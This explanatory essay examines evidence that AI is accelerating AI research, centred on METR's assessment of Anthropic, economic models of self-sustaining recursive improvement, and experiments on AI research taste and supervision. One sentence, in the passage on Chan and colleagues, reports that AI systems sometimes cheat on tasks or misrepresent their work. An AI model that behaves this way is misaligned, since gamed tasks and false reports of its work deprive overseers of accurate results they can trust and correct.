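The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

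The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

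METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. A new method can have an equally large effect without AI doing the research, as reasoning models did in 2024.

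Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. But Anthropic's own private estimate was similar. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

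A doubling of overall progress means that software progress has more than doubled. At the fifteenfold rate, effective compute grew by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, 0.7 from chips and 0.48 from software. If the total has doubled to 2.35 and chips still contribute 0.7, software now contributes 1.65, about three and a half times as much as before. This assumes that benchmark scores rise in step with effective compute, which is only roughly true.

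### How near is the loop to sustaining itself?

AI could permanently double a lab's rate of progress without causing an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists call this self-sustaining acceleration and study when it happens. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from AI helping at all with AI research to an AI developing its successors entirely alone.

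The economists estimate the strength of the feedback by breaking it into separate effects. In a simple version of the loop, a better model speeds up the search for algorithms, better algorithms make training more efficient, and more efficient training produces a better model. The strength of each effect is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying these strengths gives the strength of the whole loop, which passes the threshold if it more than offsets ideas getting harder to find.

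In a July research note for METR (2026), two of the economists say that the hardest link to measure is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. Shortages of data, experiments or compute for running AI could cause an acceleration to die out, but the economists do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who draw on the economists' work, conclude that AI's contribution is still below the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A better estimate would require labs to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

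METR's figures allow a rough independent check. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase in Anthropic's overall progress, AI alone roughly triples the speed of software progress. Effective compute grew by 2.35 orders of magnitude over the same year, so each tenfold increase in effective compute made software progress about 1.6 times as fast. If β is 0.25, as Davidson and Houlden assume, each tenfold improvement in software also makes ideas 1.8 times harder to find. Without more chips or staff, each tenfold improvement would then take slightly longer than the one before, so the loop would be just below the threshold.

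METR's lower and upper figures give much the same result. Each tenfold improvement speeds up software progress 1.4-fold if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 1.6-fold if it is 3 times as fast. The value of β matters more. The loop would already sustain itself if β were below about 0.2, but would still be far from doing so if β were 1. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed almost nothing to research a year earlier. If it already contributed a lot, the feedback is weaker than calculated here. But AI's contribution could grow faster as it takes over the tasks that people still do.

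Some readers of METR's report expect the loop to pass the threshold soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottlenecks. That is a good reason to take an early date seriously, but some bottlenecks would appear only after AI had removed the current ones, as happened with code review.

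### Can AI choose experiments and invent methods?

Whether AI can take over the rest of the work depends largely on research taste. To test this skill, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the person had suggested the better step. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for Anthropic's best model the previous November. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

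If AI came to choose experiments better than the best researchers, it could partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it learned as much from one data centre as they would from two, research effort would rise by about 30 percent, based on the AI Futures Project's figure that ten times the experimental compute raises research effort 2.5-fold.

AI does best when people have already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

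In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, running for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

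Chan and colleagues give further examples of AI's successes and failures in research. In an early proof of concept, an automated system carried out a whole project, including the idea, the experiments and the written paper, and reviewers accepted the paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In some situations, AI is also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to check the results.

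Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument fits the doubling that METR measured, which happened while people still set the direction of research. The argument gives weaker support for an intelligence explosion that continues without more chips, because a lab that cannot scale up has to rely more on new ideas.

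### What extra compute would do today

AI already writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments at the leading labs, and at Anthropic this has probably sped up the development of better models. Newer models are also better at research, so they can help more with building the next ones. But people still choose most of the research directions, and OpenAI reports that high-level planning is only a tiny part of what its agents write. No one has seen progress keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, either. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in 2026 partly because the company had much more compute than the year before.

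If a leading lab suddenly received far more chips today, it would probably use them quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. OpenAI gave other models 17 percent more compute, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction.

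Most of the new chips would therefore go to larger training runs and to experiments that people had chosen or approved. Running more agents would help less. With ten times as many agents, OpenAI would have about 31 agent-workdays for each day of human work, and its staff would have to direct and check all of them. Over the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Until AI can do more of the supervising, human attention would limit how much research the extra agents could add.

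Faster AI progress also means that a sudden supply of chips would save less time. At the old rate of fifteenfold a year, a hundredfold jump in compute would have brought AGI forward by 1.7 years. If progress is now twice as fast and stays that way, the same jump would save only about ten months.
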